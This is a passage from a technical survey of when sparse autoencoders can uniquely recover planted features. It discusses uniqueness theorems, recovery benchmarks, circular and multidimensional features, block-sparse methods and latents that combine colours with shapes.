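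Shi and colleagues report that suitable random dictionaries have the property once the number of dimensions exceeds some constant times k log(n/k). For k = 34 active features out of n = 16,384, k log(n/k) is about 210. The benchmark has 3.7 times that many dimensions, and whether that is enough depends on the constant. Checking a given dictionary directly is infeasible, because with 4,096 directions there are more than 10⁹⁶ sets of 40.

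### The same dictionary with different codes

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that two SAEs can share a dictionary but activate different features for the same input. For example, suppose a dictionary in the plane contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894), and two latents may be active. The activation (1, 1) has coefficients 1 and 1 on the first pair of directions, or 0.745 and 0.745 on the second pair. Both codes are exact, non-negative and 2-sparse. An L1 penalty would favour the second, but a TopK SAE has no such penalty.

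The theorem extends this to any k of at least 2. It proves that there is a dictionary for which every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but uses different active latents on some inputs. The dictionary in the proof lies entirely in a k-dimensional subspace, which is unlikely for one trained on real activations. So a stable dictionary doesn't imply stable codes, but the theorem doesn't establish how often codes are unstable in practice.

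Codes can also be wrong because the encoder is too simple. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the three planar directions and the planted code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE takes the inner product of the activation with each direction and sets negative results to zero, which returns (0.3, 0, 0). Part of this error is unavoidable, because (0.4, 0.2, 0) gives the same activation and no decoder could identify which code was planted. But (0.4, 0.2, 0) is the only non-negative code for this activation with at most two active features, so a method that searched for sparse codes would have found it.

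*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* shows the same weakness at scale. The paper plants 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time and coefficients of either sign, then trains SAEs from different random starts and matches their latents. For an SAE that keeps the 40 coefficients largest in absolute value, matched directions from two runs had a mean absolute cosine of 0.935, but only about 26 of the 40 active latents agreed on a typical input.

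The researchers then discarded the encoders and computed codes by *orthogonal matching pursuit*, which repeatedly adds the direction that best fits the unexplained remainder and refits all the coefficients. With the same dictionaries, about 38 of the 40 agreed. A trained encoder that refines its code in five steps did even better, with nearly complete agreement on both directions and active latents. Coherence would certify only about 3 active features for a dictionary like this one.

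A standard TopK SAE did much worse in this test, with a mean cosine of 0.606 between runs. That comparison is a little unfair, because its coefficients cannot be negative, so it would need two latents for each planted direction, and it had only one. The five-step encoder lost its advantage on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, where it reconstructed best but its runs agreed less than those of the simpler design.

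### Finding the dictionary as well

When D is unknown, limiting how many features are active at once helps only if the features appear in different combinations. Suppose two features are active at a time. Activations with "dog" and "grass" fill one plane, and activations with "dog" and "sofa" fill another. If the spark is above 4, the two planes meet only in the line along "dog", so the data determine its direction. But if "dog" and "collar" are always active together, the data determine only the plane that contains both.

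Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein turned this idea into a uniqueness theorem in 2006. They assume that every code has exactly k non-zero coefficients and that the spark is above 2k. They also require at least k + 1 activations from every possible set of k features, with coefficients varied enough to rule out coincidences. The dictionary is then unique up to reordering and rescaling. For 34 active features out of 16,384, the theorem requires more than 10¹⁰⁶ activations.

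Hillar and Sommer proved related results in 2015, including some for randomly drawn data. Under their conditions, any method that reconstructs the data within the sparsity limit has recovered the original dictionary and codes. But the number of samples required for these guarantees grows with the number of possible active sets.

Gribonval and Schnass had avoided the combinatorial count in 2010 by proving a weaker guarantee. They looked for the dictionary that reproduces the data with the smallest total L1 norm of the coefficients. For n planted directions in n dimensions, with low coherence and random sparse coefficients, a number of samples proportional to n log n is enough to make the planted dictionary a *local* minimum with high probability. Small changes to it raise the L1 norm, but a quite different dictionary might have a lower one. This part of their work doesn't cover dictionaries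 with more directions than dimensions.

For sparsity to single out one dictionary, features must appear in varied combinations. Wang and colleagues infer uniqueness from the spark condition alone, but "dog" and "collar" are a counterexample if they are always active together. We can replace their directions with two others in the same plane that have a slightly wider angle between them. Every coefficient stays non-negative, and no code becomes less sparse.

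The paper's experiment avoids this flaw by drawing its active sets at random. It plants 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with 5 active at a time. A standard TopK SAE reached a mean cosine of 0.479 with the planted directions. An ordered SAE, which learns to reconstruct from its first latent, its first two latents, and so on, reached 0.814. The standard SAE's reconstruction error was 3.5 times the ordered SAE's, so its low score reflects a worse dictionary, not an equally good alternative.

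### Near-identifiable SAEs

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* also has a positive theorem, which places conditions on the active sets that occur instead of requiring every possible active set to occur.

- *Approximate restricted isometry.* D roughly preserves length for codes on the union of any two active sets that occur in the data.
- *Rich supports.* For every feature, two active sets occur that have only this feature in common.
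- *Varied strengths.* Within each active set, the coefficients spread over a region of positive volume.
- *Low error.* The reconstruction error is below a small bound on every input.

Two SAEs with the same number of latents and the same k then have nearly the same directions and codes, up to order and sign. The remaining difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. The proof adapts the argument about intersecting planes to allow for small errors.

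The original condition on strengths required only a single varied batch of codes. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, the researchers found this too weak, because the batch must also share one active set in the *other* SAE. They replaced it with a stronger condition that ensures such a batch exists. A testbed in which every active feature has strength exactly 1 doesn't satisfy the stronger condition.

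The theorem is about agreement between two SAEs, and the researchers don't claim that a trained SAE recovers a network's true features. But the proof applies to any two dictionaries that meet its conditions. On a testbed, if the planted list meets them, any SAE of the same size that also meets them must match the list.

Feature trees violate the condition on supports. Every active set that contains "golden retriever" also contains "dog", so no two such sets share only "golden retriever".

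The bound on the error is also extremely strict. It shrinks as the number of possible active sets grows, and there are more than 10⁹⁶ such sets when 40 of 4,096 latents are active. No SAE in the experiments comes close to meeting the bound. We can use the theorem to understand which properties of the data determine a single dictionary, but not to certify a particular trained SAE.

### What extra latents allow

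All these uniqueness theorems fix the number of directions in advance, and a method that must guess the number has more freedom. Cui and colleagues prove a uniqueness result for SAEs that are trained only on reconstruction and whose encoder and decoder use the same directions. When features are so sparse that practically no two are ever active together, the planted directions are an optimal solution, and they are the only one, up to order, if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features.

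Sparsity can fail to single out one dictionary with just one additional latent, as in the earlier example where three turned latents reconstruct two planted features perfectly. The theorem also requires that no two planted directions have a positive cosine. At most 1,536 directions in 768 dimensions can meet that condition, so the theorem does not apply to a dictionary of 16,384 directions.

Cui and colleagues conclude that SAEs cannot fully separate features at realistic levels of sparsity. Their results support this for SAEs with a one-step encoder and no sparsity penalty, but the five-step encoder did very well with 40 active features. Their remedy, which gives some dimensions more weight in the reconstruction error, raised an automated interpretability score on Pythia-160M by 3.8 points on average. That score measures how well a language model can describe the latents, so it is only indirect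 evidence of recovery.

Tang and colleagues, whose zero-loss theorem concerns SAEs with spare latents, built the *Linear Representation Bench* to study cases where SAEs fail to recover known features. By default, it plants 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each independently active on 1 percent of inputs. An optimiser adjusts the feature directions until no two have a cosine above 0.1, though cosines can fall below −0.1. The SAEs have 16,000 latents, and a feature counts as recovered if the absolute cosine between its direction and some latent's encoder direction is above 0.95.

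Their proposed remedy, *feature anchoring*, requires knowing some of the feature directions in advance. A penalty pulls some latents towards those directions in both the encoder and the decoder. In the main experiment, they anchored 100 of the 1,000 features and scored only the other 900.

| SAE design | Recovered, without and with anchoring | Mean best cosine, without and with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
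| ReLU | 0% → 0% | 0.205 → 0.246 |
| JumpReLU | 0% → 0% | 0.237 → 0.333 |
| TopK | 84.9% → 87.6% | 0.983 → 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% → 89.4% | 0.981 → 0.988 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% → 87.3% | 0.982 → 0.985 |

(JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs, and Matryoshka SAEs must reconstruct at several levels of sparsity.)

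Anchoring improves recovery by only 3 to 5 percentage points where recovery was already high. The limit on active latents matters more. In a separate comparison, a TopK SAE without anchors recovered 86.7 percent of the features when it could use 128 latents per input, 93.9 percent with 64, and all of them with 32. About 10 planted features are active on an average input, so a limit of 128 leaves room for alternatives that describe the same activation with more latents.

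These experiments are also a poor test of the zero-loss theorem. The theorem concerns inputs with a single active feature, which make up fewer than one in 2,000 inputs on the default benchmark. Tang and colleagues bound the gap between the approximate loss and the real one, but with these settings the bound is 100 times the largest possible error on any input, which is too loose to be useful. The planted features are independent and non-Gaussian, so Forré's theorem makes their directions unique among independent sources. The ReLU SAE's near-zero recovery therefore shows that its training objective failed to select the planted list, not that the data allow more than one list.

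Tang and colleagues also tried anchoring on image representations from CLIP, a model that links pictures and text. With 30 anchors, recovery by a TopK SAE rose from 0 to 24 percent. Because the true features were unknown, they used the average representation of each image class instead, both as anchors and as the targets for measuring recovery. The gain may therefore show only that anchoring moves latents towards class averages.

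### When a feature may fragment

Chen and colleagues define identifiability in a way that lets a planted feature split into several directions, so they don't fix the number of features. They prove that an identifiable decomposition exists if each input has only a few active features, active features are strong enough on average, different directions are nearly perpendicular, and features seldom occur together. For the last condition, among the inputs where a given feature is active, the share that also contain any one other feature must be far below 1/√n.

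The last condition matters because, if no other feature often appears with "dog", the average of all activations that contain "dog" points mostly along its direction. Chen and colleagues prove something similar for suitable weighted combinations of activations. Unlike Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, they don't need every possible active set, and they assume no probability distribution for the coefficients.

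Their simulation has 256 features in 48 dimensions, with at most 3 active at a time. The co-occurrence threshold is 1/16, or about 6 percent. An SAE trained with their algorithm recovered the features when co-occurrence was well below this threshold, and recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached it. For 16,384 features, the threshold is 0.8 percent. Independent features can stay below it if none is active on more than 0.8 percent of inputs. Features in a tree can exceed it, because "dog" is active whenever "golden retriever" is.

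The guarantee compares only decompositions that meet the same conditions, so it doesn't exclude an alternative in which some features often occur together. It also ensures only that some decomposition of the data is identifiable, not that the planted one is. If a designer plants a finer list of features than the data require, the identifiable list may be coarser.

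## What counts as recovery when a feature fills a plane or a larger subspace?

The theorems on sparsity give each feature a single direction, but some properties don't fit on a line. Days of the week form a cycle, so representing them with a single coefficient puts two neighbouring days at opposite ends of a line. Two coefficients can arrange the days in a ring, where every day keeps both neighbours. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found this arrangement in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results in two dimensions. In one group the seven days lay around a circle in calendar order, and in another the months formed a circle.

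A testbed can imitate such a feature with two perpendicular directions, d₁ and d₂, and coefficients cos θ and sin θ, where the angle θ varies from input to input. The designer has to choose one pair of directions, but the plane contains infinitely many such pairs, and a method may return a different one.

### When axes inside a plane are real

Whether the planted pair is special depends on how the coefficients are distributed.

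- *Points concentrated on the axes.* If the two coefficients are rarely non-zero together, sparsity singles out the planted pair, as it did for features active one at a time.
- *A round Gaussian cloud.* As we saw with the 45-degree turn, every pair of perpendicular axes does equally well.
- *A uniform circle.* The circle also looks the same after any turn. Its coefficients are uncorrelated but dependent, because their squares always add up to 1, and no turn makes them independent.

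Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift separates it into two parts that are either independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds might be parts that are never active together. They measure the first kind by the smallest mutual information between the axes over all rotations, and the second by the largest share of points that any one projection brings close to zero. When they ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by a combination of the two measures, the circle of days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th.

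Whether a feature is reducible is a separate question from whether its axes are arbitrary. The axes are arbitrary for both the Gaussian cloud, which is reducible, and the circle, which isn't. To find out whether axes are arbitrary, a designer should check whether rotating them changes anything specified in the assumptions.

The weekdays may not be a good example of a circle. Seven evenly spaced points look the same only after turns by multiples of 51.4 degrees. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the arcs between the days mean anything in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving an activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours. When a prompt left the day less certain, the activation moved towards the centre, not around the ring towards the other day.

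The weekday ring looks a lot like seven ordinary features in the same plane, each with its own direction and strength. A dictionary with one latent per day would need one coefficient to describe each point, while a dictionary with two perpendicular latents would usually need two. So an SAE that "breaks up" the ring into seven latents may give the better description. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are discrete, so the result may not carry over to a continuous property such as colour.

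### What a turned basis costs

Suppose the circle really is uniform and a method returns perpendicular axes turned by an angle θ. Nothing is missing, since the learned pair reproduces every point. For angles up to 45 degrees, the best matching pairs each learned direction with the planted one θ away, so the decoder MCC (the mean absolute cosine after matching) is cos θ. Beyond 45 degrees the partners swap and the score rises again. For a random angle, the average is

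$$\frac{4}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/4}\cos\theta\,d\theta = \frac{2\sqrt2}{\pi} \approx 0.90$$

and the worst score is 0.707, at 45 degrees. A threshold makes this much more severe. Tang and colleagues require a cosine above 0.95, and a randomly turned pair would fail that test about 60 percent of the time.

The score can fall further in larger subspaces. With d dimensions, the cosines between learned and planted directions are the entries of a d × d rotation matrix. If all the entries have the same absolute value, every matching scores 1/√d. No rotation can score lower, because the squared entries sum to 1 in every row and column, and van der Waerden's theorem on the permanents of such matrices implies that some matching averages at least 1/√d.

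The average score over random rotations has no simple formula above two dimensions, but we can bound it. Matching each planted direction to its closest learned direction, even if two share the same match, never lowers the score. The average of this more generous score is easy to compute and gives the upper limits below.

| Dimensions of the feature | Worst decoder MCC | Average decoder MCC |
|---|---|---|
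| 2 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.50 | below 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.25 | below 0.53 |
| 768 | 0.04 | below 0.13 |

A better measure here compares the subspaces directly. Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis for the planted subspace and those of V one for the learned subspace, both with k columns. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the *principal angles* between the subspaces, and the mean of their squares is the *subspace overlap*:

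$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|U^\top V\|_F^2}{k} = \frac{\text{tr}(P_U P_V)}{k}$$

The matrices P_U = UUᵀ and P_V = VVᵀ project onto the planted and learned subspaces. If the learned basis V is a rotated copy of the planted basis U, then V = UR for some rotation R, so UᵀV = R. All the singular values of a rotation are 1, so the overlap is 1 whatever the angle. Two planes that share one line but are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5.

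A high overlap does not always show that a method has recovered the planted features. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a D-dimensional space have an average overlap of k/D, which is 0.003 for planes in 768 dimensions but 1 if the subspaces fill the whole space. Any complete basis would therefore get a perfect score on a testbed with 768 Gaussian features in 768 dimensions. Dividing by the planted dimension k ignores any extra dimensions in the learned subspace, so we should divide by the larger of the two dimensions instead. Overlap also stays at 1 when a method finds the right subspace but misses meaningful individual directions within it, so it would be wrong to use it for "dog" and "sofa", which are separate features even though together they span a plane.

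### Guarantees for subspaces

Statisticians have studied this kind of recovery since the 1990s. Cardoso proposed a multidimensional version of ICA in 1998, and Hyvärinen and Hoyer developed *independent subspace analysis* (ISA) in 2000. In the model, as Hyvärinen and Köster, in *FastISA*, describe it, components in different subspaces are independent but components in the same subspace depend on one another. We can write it as

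$$x = \sum_g A_g s_g$$

where s_g is the list of coefficients for feature g and the columns of A_g span its subspace. An invertible matrix can again mix the coefficients inside a block without changing the data, and the model assumes nothing about those coefficients that would rule the new ones out. At best, then, ISA can determine each subspace, but never a basis for it.

Even the subspaces are ambiguous if they can be divided further. With three independent coefficients a, b and c, the blocks {a, b} and {c} satisfy the model, and so do {a} and {b, c}. Theis (2006), in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, therefore introduced *irreducible* subspaces, which cannot be divided into independent parts. This also removed the need to assume blocks of equal size. A later paper, *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility*, sketches a proof that the decomposition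 into such subspaces is unique. The exception for Gaussian sources carries over from ICA. The limit on the number of sources does too, because the method looks for a basis of the whole space, and a testbed with superposition has too many directions to form one.

Grouping features by independence can also make the blocks too large. Two features that are never active together are dependent, so ISA puts them in one plane and doesn't determine their axes within it, although a sparsity criterion would find those axes easily. "Irreducible" is therefore a weaker condition here than it is for Engels and colleagues, who also separate features that exclude each other.

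In practice, one can often recover the subspaces by running ordinary ICA and then sorting its components into blocks. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz prove in *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* that this works under certain conditions. One sufficient condition is that each block is spherically symmetric, as the uniform circle is. On the circle, ICA returns a pair of axes at an arbitrary angle, and the sorting step groups them into one block. A recovery test that skipped the sorting step and compared these axes with the planted ones would score this correct result too low.

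The nonlinear counterpart is *block identifiability*. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) defines a true block c as recovered if the learned block is ĉ = h(c) for some invertible function h. The learned block then contains all the information about c and nothing else. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) states the same condition for a full list of blocks, which may be recovered in a different order. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) points out that with blocks of size one, this condition becomes the elementwise guarantee for single features.

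That paper also defines a stricter version in which h must be affine, which is the natural choice for testbeds that mix features linearly. An overlap of 1 between the learned and planted planes doesn't establish this version, because it concerns coefficients as well as directions. The two planes can coincide while the learned latents also respond to another feature that has a component in the plane.

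### Why ordinary SAEs use so many latents

An SAE has no blocks, and usually covers a multi-dimensional feature with many separate latents. A circle of radius 1 shows why. Four latents along d₁, −d₁, d₂ and −d₂ reproduce every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. A larger set of evenly spaced latents also reproduces every point if the two nearest to it are active. L0 is 2 in both cases (except at points exactly on a latent), so a TopK SAE with two active latents can reconstruct the circle equally well with four latents or twenty-four. An L1 penalty favors more latents, but the benefit of adding them soon becomes small. The average L1 is 1.27 with 4 latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.01 with 24.

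*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trains SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on such a circle. They *tile* it, with each latent active on its own arc, and in doing so they lower their loss slightly. The paper's worry is that an SAE might spend latents on this small gain instead of on rarer features. (A *manifold* is a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle or a sphere, and a concept manifold is one whose points stand for the values of a concept.)

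Tiling becomes unavoidable if the SAE can't activate enough latents at once. With only one active latent, the worst error on the circle is sin(180°/n) for n evenly spaced latents, or 0.38 for 8 latents and 0.13 for 24. An error of 0.01 takes 315. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general lower bound for features that vary in all d of their dimensions. If at most k < d directions may be active, the number needed is at least

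$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where t is the length of the activation, ε the largest error allowed and C a constant that doesn't depend on ε. For a four-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies this bound by 8 when k is 1, by 2 when k is 2 and by 1.26 when k is 3. At k = 4 the growth stops, because four directions are enough for any accuracy if coefficients can have either sign.

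They also prove that an L1 penalty favours extra latents even when a complete basis is available. If activations spread evenly over a sphere and the penalty isn't too strong, adding any other direction in the subspace to a basis strictly lowers the best achievable loss. So the planted basis is not an optimum of this objective once the SAE has a spare latent. They don't extend this result to TopK SAEs.

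Language models show much the same pattern. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. An SAE *captures* the manifold if a small fixed group of latents, numbering no more than the subspace's dimension, reproduces every point. It *shatters* the manifold if different latents handle different regions with almost no sharing. *Dilution* is in between, with overlapping sets of active latents but no small group that reproduces every point. They trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well past each manifold's dimension, which is dilution. When tested on years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit and others that encoded the decade.

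They suggest that equivalent tilings may also explain why SAEs trained on the same data disagree. This is plausible for a uniform circle, where rotating all the latents by the same angle changes nothing.

### Learning and scoring whole blocks

Several research groups responded in 2026 by making the block the unit of the dictionary. The *block-sparse featurizers* of Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the code into small blocks and choose which are active by the length of each block's code. Rotating the basis within a block doesn't change that length, so the model has no preferred axes there. The subspace-aware SAEs of Dalili and Mahdavi choose blocks in the same way and add a penalty that shrinks dimensions a block doesn't need. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, every optimum of their objective handles almost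 all inputs with one block that spans exactly the feature's subspace. The proof doesn't cover several features active at once.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested the block-sparse design independently. The studies all plant multi-dimensional features but score recovery differently.

| Study | Planted features | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
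| Bhalla and colleagues | 48 shapes in 128 dimensions | Share of a feature's contribution (R²) that survives if only as many latents remain as it has dimensions | Best when about 4 latents are active |
| Fel and colleagues | Lines and curved shapes | R² of the one block that best predicts the feature's presence | 0.93 to 0.97, against about 0.53 for a TopK SAE |
| Jerpelea and Ananthram | 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes in 128 dimensions | R² of the one block whose activity correlates best with the feature | 0.77, against 0.36 for an SAE |
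| Dalili and Mahdavi | 256 subspaces of 1 to 16 dimensions in 768 | Number of latents or groups needed to account for 90 percent of a feature | For 16 dimensions, 1.2 groups against 31.8 latents |

These scores don't compare learned directions with planted axes, so an arbitrary rotation doesn't lower them. But they have other biases, mostly against ordinary SAEs.

The score used by Bhalla and colleagues allows two latents for a circle. They define SAE codes as non-negative, and two directions with non-negative coefficients cover less than half of a plane. The four-latent solution above reproduces a centred circle perfectly but would score only 0.5. The same effect may explain part of the dilution on Llama.

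The last row of the table has a similar problem. Dalili and Mahdavi count latents by how much each contributes, but count groups by how much of the subspace their directions span. TopK SAEs used 2.0 latents for one-dimensional features, 8.1 for four dimensions and 31.8 for sixteen. This is close to two per dimension, as we'd expect if positive and negative values need separate latents. Half of them would probably be enough if latents were also judged by the span of their directions. The score also ignores unused capacity, so a group of width 16 that represents a single line counts as one perfect unit.

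Real tiling did occur in their test when the limit on active latents was tight. Each input contains four features, which can need 64 active latents in total. When the limit fell from 64 to 32, the count for sixteen-dimensional features rose from 31.8 to 646.8. The share of variance explained within those features also fell from 93 to 47 percent, so the tiled solution was a much worse reconstruction, not an equally correct alternative.

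In Jerpelea and Ananthram's experiment, part of the SAE's low score came from looking at one latent at a time. When they sorted its latents into groups after training, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.65, most of the way to the block method's 0.77. With correlated features, the same grouping reached only 0.59, while the block method stayed at 0.77.

Their block-sparse featurizers made mistakes too, splitting some shapes across two blocks that ended up almost perpendicular. This happened even when the features were independent and there were exactly as many blocks as features. Each feature landed in a single block in at least one of ten training runs, so each could be recovered whole. A split like this isn't a valid alternative under ISA's assumptions, because the two halves of an irreducible shape depend on each other. Changing the selection rule so that two overlapping blocks can't be active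 together raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 percent.

Blocks can also be too big. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three separate linear features in one three-dimensional block, and all four of their attempts to train blocks of mixed sizes failed. Dalili and Mahdavi's penalty helps only partly. In groups of width 10 that matched one-dimensional features, it lowered the effective number of dimensions from 7.1 to 4.2.

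GPT-2 has no planted subspaces, so Dalili and Mahdavi test whether a group that detects a family of words, such as weekdays, can also be used to identify which member is present. A classifier using one group of width six was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for one using up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. They acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't provide meaningful coordinates within it. One of their groups responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the same six dimensions. Without a list of planted features to check against, it's hard to say whether that group represents one feature or combines four.

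## Is a latent for "blue square" wrong when the planted features were "blue" and "square"?

A single latent can also combine features. Suppose a designer plants three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle) as six perpendicular directions of length 1. Every input has exactly one colour and one shape, both at strength 1, so only nine activations are possible. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show what a larger SAE might do. An SAE with six latents can learn the planted features and use two of them for each input, while an SAE with nine can learn the combinations, such as "blue square" and "red circle", and use only one.

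Both lists rebuild all nine activations exactly. The combinations lower L0 from 2 to 1 and L1 from 2 to 1.41, so the usual training objectives favour them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts "red triangle" latents among the typical failures of training for sparsity. Comparing latents with the planted directions would also count "blue square" as a failure, because its cosine with "blue" is only 0.71. But nine fixed points provide very little evidence about which list is right.

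### What nine points leave open

Write c_i for the direction of colour i and s_j for the direction of shape j. For any vector v,

$$c_i + s_j = (c_i + v) + (s_j - v)$$

So we can add v to every colour and subtract it from every shape without changing any activation. If v is the negative of the "red" direction, "red" becomes zero, "blue" becomes "blue minus red", and the shapes become "red circle", "red square" and "red triangle". The new list has only five directions, its coefficients are still non-negative, and its average L0 is 1.67.

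Counting dimensions gives the same result. Starting from "red circle", we can reach the other eight activations with two independent changes of colour and two of shape. The starting activation and these four changes span at most five dimensions, so the nine activations can't determine six independent directions.

The designer might try to exclude these shifts by stating that all six directions are perpendicular, with length 1 and strength 1. At least one other list still qualifies. Its v is a third of the difference between the sum of the shapes and the sum of the colours, and this shift reflects the planted directions across the five-dimensional space that contains the data. Each reflected direction has a cosine of 0.67 with its planted partner, so a method that returned this list would score 0.67 even though it satisfied every stated assumption.

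Other inputs would help, but more samples of the same nine points would not. One input with blue and no shape rules out every shift, because blue + v equals blue only if v is zero. Varying the strengths of color and shape independently also works. Each of the nine combinations then spans a plane, and the planes for blue squares and blue circles meet only along "blue". A dictionary of six directions that rebuilds each of the nine planes from two of its directions must be the planted one.

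Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a broader result of this kind. Suppose inputs have at most K active features, every set of K features occurs, and the strengths within each set vary enough. Then a well-behaved dictionary needs at least K active latents per input to reproduce the data exactly, and any dictionary with fewer directions needs at least 2K. (A well-behaved dictionary never shrinks a sparse code too much, which is half of the restricted isometry property.) The nine combinations need only one active latent instead of two because the strengths never vary. Even when the strengths vary, the theorem doesn't quite fit colours and shapes, because two colours never appear together, but the argument about planes still applies.

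### The 2024 toy-model dispute

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the L1 penalty might lead SAEs to learn common combinations instead of the individual features. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in the LessWrong post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on the smallest possible case, two pairs of features that we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Each input contained one colour and one shape, all four combinations were equally likely, and strengths were uniform between 0 and 1. The colour and shape always had equal strength in one dataset and independent strengths in the other.

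A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions. It put the two colours at opposite ends of one line and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular line. The researchers then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations and compared the latents with these four directions.

With equal strengths, the SAEs mostly learned diagonals, each halfway between a colour and a shape. At one setting, only one of five runs found any planted direction. Anders and colleagues varied the learning rate and the L1 coefficient a hundredfold and found one setting that mostly recovered the planted directions. To their surprise, independent strengths gave even cleaner diagonals. A few runs with a high learning rate and a low L1 coefficient found the planted directions, but other runs at those settings reached a lower loss with diagonals.

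They also tried a remedy Till had proposed, a penalty on the cosines between latents. It didn't help, because rotating all four latents together leaves the angles between them unchanged. A version that penalised absolute cosines sometimes made two latents collapse onto the same direction. When they let 75 percent of inputs contain only one feature, the SAEs found the planted directions more often, but still not reliably.

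In the comments, one reader objected that the SAEs had not failed. They had been given only points in a plane, with no information about which axes the researchers had chosen. They had found four directions in two opposite pairs, which the reader considered a success. Another reader argued that the diagonals described the data better than the researchers' axes, because they were the principal components (the directions of greatest variance) and gave a lower L1 penalty.

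Anders accepted the criticism that the true features of the equal-strength data were not the ones the post had claimed. But Anders explained that the post had called the result a failure because researchers use SAEs to look for the underlying features of language models, so an SAE that can't return known features is a concern. Anders later doubted that this kind of dataset was the best way to study combinations.

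### Testing the objection

We can check the objection on an idealised version of the data, with the colours at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the shapes at (0, 1) and (0, −1).

With equal strengths, every activation has the form (±a, ±a), so all the points lie on the two diagonals. Adding v to every colour and subtracting it from every shape again leaves the activations unchanged. Representing each activation takes one active latent with the diagonals, at a mean L1 of 0.71, and two with the planted directions, at a mean L1 of 1.00. The objection is correct in this case, because the data don't contain the information needed to recover the planted list.

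With independent strengths, the points fill a square evenly, and its sides are parallel to the planted axes. ICA would find these axes, as it does for any evenly filled square. The objection therefore fails for this dataset. The SAE looks for something else, however. If we turn the four latents by an angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees, the mean L1 becomes

$$L(\theta) = \cos\theta + \frac{\sin^2\theta}{3\cos\theta}$$

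This penalty is highest on the planted axes, at 1.00, and falls steadily to 0.96 at 30 degrees and 0.94 on the diagonals. L0 is 2 at every angle, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The data contain enough information to identify the planted axes, but the training objective is lower on the diagonals, so a better optimiser would find the diagonals more reliably.

The second reader was therefore right about L1 but wrong about principal components. Both idealised datasets have equal variance in every direction, so no direction is more of a principal component than any other.

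The runs with single features differ because an input with one active feature has a mean L1 of 0.5 on the planted axes and 0.71 on the diagonals. Once more than about 22 percent of inputs are like this, the planted axes have the lower mean L1 overall. At 75 percent, the means are 0.63 for the planted axes and 0.77 for the diagonals. If the network arranged its features in the same way as before, the data and the objective both favoured the planted list, and the runs that still ended on diagonals were failures of training. One commenter had already noticed that many of the SAEs did not reach the optimum of their objective.

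The post's three experiments thus produced similar plots for three different reasons, and only the equal-strength data make the diagonals an equally correct answer.

Anders and colleagues expected the problem to shrink as the sets of colours and shapes grow. Two colours and two shapes give four features and four combinations, so an SAE needs no more latents to represent every combination than to represent every feature. A hundred of each give 200 features but 10,000 combinations. Each combination is then rare, and an SAE with a few hundred latents can't cover them all.

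### Do larger dictionaries combine more?

Language models have no planted list of features, so Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the same GPT-2 Small activations. Using a method called *stitching*, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error.

A latent from the larger SAE counts as *novel* if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one is below 0.7. Adding a novel latent to the smaller SAE usually lowers the error. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure", and the 768-latent SAE has no similar latent. Adding all the novel latents from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one lowered the error by almost 10 percent, so the smaller SAE had left information out.

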